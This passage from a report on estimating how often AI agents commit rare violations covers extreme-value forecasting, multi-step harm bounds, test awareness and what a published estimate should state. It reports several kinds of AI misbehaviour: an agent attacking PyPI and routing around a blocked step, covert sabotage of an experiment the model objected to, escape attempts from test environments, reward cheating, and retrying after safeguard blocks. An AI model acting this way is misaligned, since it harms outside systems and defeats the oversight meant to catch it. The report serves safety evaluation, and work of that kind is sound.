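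### Forecasting the riskiest cases

Extreme-value extrapolation uses the riskiest cases in a small test to predict the riskiest cases in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a version for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces harmful output. A query can have a small elicitation probability even if the model refuses every time the evaluator tries it.

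The method converts each elicitation probability, p, into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, predicts a straight line for many kinds of data.

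An example with round numbers shows what the line implies. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 tasks lead to a violation at least 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1% of the time. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again for each further factor of ten:

| Tasks | Probability of a violation at least |
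|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries for each, designed to obtain instructions for making it. For most experiments, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer from the tested model's output probabilities, so they didn't have to sample thousands of replies. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured value.

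The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The method gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Jones and colleagues note that a forecast based on only ten queries is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

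The highest risk for a single query is also a different quantity from the overall rate. To get the chance that at least one of n queries produces harm when each is run once, the method simulates an elicitation probability for every query and calculates:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Agents are harder to forecast than single replies. The hypothetical developer ran each task 50 times without a violation, so it estimates a probability of zero for every task, and the score is undefined at zero. Measuring a probability of 0.1% by repetition would take thousands of runs of each task. The evaluator can use less compute by saving the state just before a decisive action and sampling only the next step many times, but must then also estimate how often runs reach that state.

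The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in use. It can predict the results of a larger number of similar queries, but not of a new kind of query.

### Harms that take several steps

Some harms require an agent to complete a series of difficult steps. Complete successes are too rare to observe, so evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such a test shows when the agent fails every time. The answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

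The example has four steps, and the agent fails ten tests at each. If the agent has the same chance p of passing a test at every step, the chance that it fails all 40 is (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so the tests cannot rule out a pass rate of 8.8% per step at 97.5% confidence.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four steps in a row. The chance of doing so from a given starting point is 0.088^4, or about 6.02 in 100,000. In B attempts at single steps, there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, so the chance of completing the task is at most:

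(B − 3) × 0.0000602

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. With an 8.8% chance of success each time, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 failed tests therefore support a 1% risk limit for only 10 attempts.

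More testing helps far less when failures don't reset progress. With 100 failed tests at each step, the same reasoning gives a limit of only about 90 attempts in that case, compared with about 1.4 million when every failure resets progress.

In a real attack, an agent can often keep some of its progress, because an account it created still exists after its next attempt fails. In AISI's July test, later agents even used accounts left by an earlier one. An evaluator who resets the environment between test runs should not assume that a customer's system will be reset too.

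The calculation also requires that there is no other route to the goal. This condition can fail, as it did in Mythos 5's attack on PyPI. According to Anthropic, the model could not pay for a phone number to register an email address, so it found a free, disposable email service instead. A test of whether the model could obtain a phone number would have recorded a failure at a step the model did not need.

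The other main condition is that the agent's chance of passing a step in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check this. Suppose 10% of customers have a set-up in which every step succeeds, and the rest have one in which every step fails. If each step were tested on a fresh set-up, the estimated chance would be 10% per step, and so 1% for passing two steps in two attempts. The actual chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first step is certain to pass the second.

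### Why tests may overstate the rate

Tests often remove protections that customers have, such as the cyber safeguards that AISI switched off in July. The agents also had internet access, which was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic. Anthropic argues that its own incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

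An evaluator can allow for safeguards by multiplying the share of runs with an attempt by the share of those runs in which the safeguards fail. If attempts occur in 3 of every 100,000 runs and safeguards stop the agent in 90% of those runs, completed violations occur in 3 of every million runs. The 90% must be a share of runs rather than individual actions, because an agent may try again after a block. In Anthropic's limited reruns with its auto-mode classifier, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, although the classifier usually blocked those too.

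Evaluators also tend to choose scenarios that produce bad behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for such scenarios and ran them on a range of models. In one, an AI research agent learns that an experiment it objected to will go ahead anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, one other model did so once, and the remaining ten models never did in 200 runs.

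The 11 cases show that this behaviour recurs in Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 95% range of 34% to 74% for its rate in this scenario. They can't be used to estimate how often the model sabotages research in general, because Lynch and colleagues kept the scenario for its striking results and had refined it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, since another model might sabotage the experiment in a slightly different version. Even in this version, the rate for each of the ten models with no sabotage in 20 runs has an upper bound of 14%.

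A model may also behave worse in a simulation because it correctly believes that nobody will be harmed. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's scenario, it appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. It never took such an action after stating that both the infrastructure and the people or organisations were real.

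This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation during its actual attack. For an agent like this, the rate in use also depends on how often it mistakes real systems for simulated ones, which a simulation cannot measure.

### Why tests may understate it

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. A cautious evaluator could count runs in which the agent suspected a test as giving no opportunity for a violation. If the hypothetical developer's agent voiced this suspicion in 60% of runs, spread evenly across tasks, the bound would rise from 1.7 to about 4.3 in 10,000.

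That adjustment is rough. An agent may suspect a test without writing it down, and it may be most suspicious in the riskiest tasks, which would leave mostly runs on safe tasks. Suspicion also doesn't always improve behaviour. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test more often than any other model did. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it said so and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain.

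A corpus can also lack the situation that matters most. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its audits therefore found no behaviour this severe. Repeating them a thousand times would have lowered the upper bound for the situations they covered without revealing the problem. Anthropic has since added this kind of exercise and is adapting its evaluations to cover runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents, but it expects other gaps remain.

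The evaluator can find some of these gaps by reading a random sample of logged customer runs, recording the features of each situation, and checking whether the test corpus contains similar ones. If 50 of 1,000 customer runs have no counterpart in the corpus, the test rate applies to about 95% of use, and the evaluator should report that share. A sample of 1,000 runs will still usually miss a situation that arises once in 10,000 runs.

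New models add more uncertainty. A model can improve greatly in one situation and much less in another, as two of Anthropic's simulated tests show:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempt to escape the test environment during coding or data work |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An evaluator who used only the hacking scenario would conclude that Mythos 5.1 has about 40% of the risk of Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts in the second test. Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than Mythos 5 in the hacking scenario and slightly worse in the second test. Because the ratio between two models' rates differs between tests, no single ratio can convert an old model's rate in use into a forecast for a new one.

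Changes in training can have effects that tests miss. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few early exercises that reward a model for accepting failure on an impossible task. The version without them performed slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

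These arguments apply to different parts of the calculation, so they do not cancel out. Permissive settings and selected scenarios mostly inflate the violation rate within a known situation. Missing situations lower the estimate of the total, and no factor based on known situations can correct for them. Test awareness could raise or lower the rate.

The evaluator can get some evidence of how much rates in tests and in use differ overall by measuring a milder, more common violation in both. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of test runs and 0.5% of comparable customer runs, reviewed in the same way. The test rate for that behaviour is then four times the rate in use. The evaluator could divide the test rate of a rare, severe violation by four, but this assumes that testing changes both rates by the same factor, so the evaluator should also publish the unadjusted rate.

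### What a published estimate should state

Readers can judge an estimate only if the developer publishes enough detail to repeat the calculation. Kaur found that developers rarely do. This omission is especially serious when the published rate is zero. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reports 0% for eight production models but gives no run count beside the result. A variant of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar of roughly 26% to 52%, which is about what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, the upper bound on its attack rate would be about 6%.

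Outside review is limited by the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

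Reviewers with that access can check whether an argument is sound, but they cannot recount the violations or detect whether a batch of runs was left out of the denominator. The risk report's central claims are also mostly expressed in words rather than numbers, for example that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Words may be appropriate for a judgement about a model's general disposition, which no count of runs can settle, but a claim about how often agents commit violations needs numbers.

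The checklist below covers what a published estimate should include, with entries for the hypothetical developer:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The event and the lowest severity counted | A tool call that would, if it worked, probe, enter or alter an outside system, or deceive an outsider |
| The unit and the denominator | 100,000 runs, all with a working internet connection |
| The agent and its conditions | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions and active safeguards |
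| The raw result | No confirmed violations and no unresolved runs |
| Repeated or linked runs | 2,000 tasks with 50 runs each; assumed correlation 0.05; about 29,000 effective runs |
| The review process and its sensitivity | Found 60 of 100 known violations; people checked every flag |
| The stopping rule | Number of runs fixed before the test |
| The bound and confidence level | 1.7 in 10,000 at 95% if sensitivity is exactly 60%; 2.6 in 10,000 after allowing for uncertainty in it |
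| Any prior or forecasting model | None |
| The mix of tasks | Share of each kind of work in the test and in customers' use |
| Signs that the agent recognised the test | Share of runs in which it said so, with separate results for those runs |
| Known gaps | Situations in customers' logs that the test did not include |
| Outside checks | Who reviewed the estimate, which records they could see and whether the developer could veto publication |
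| The expected number in use | Up to 170 violations in a million runs at the first bound, or 260 at the second, if the test rate carries over |
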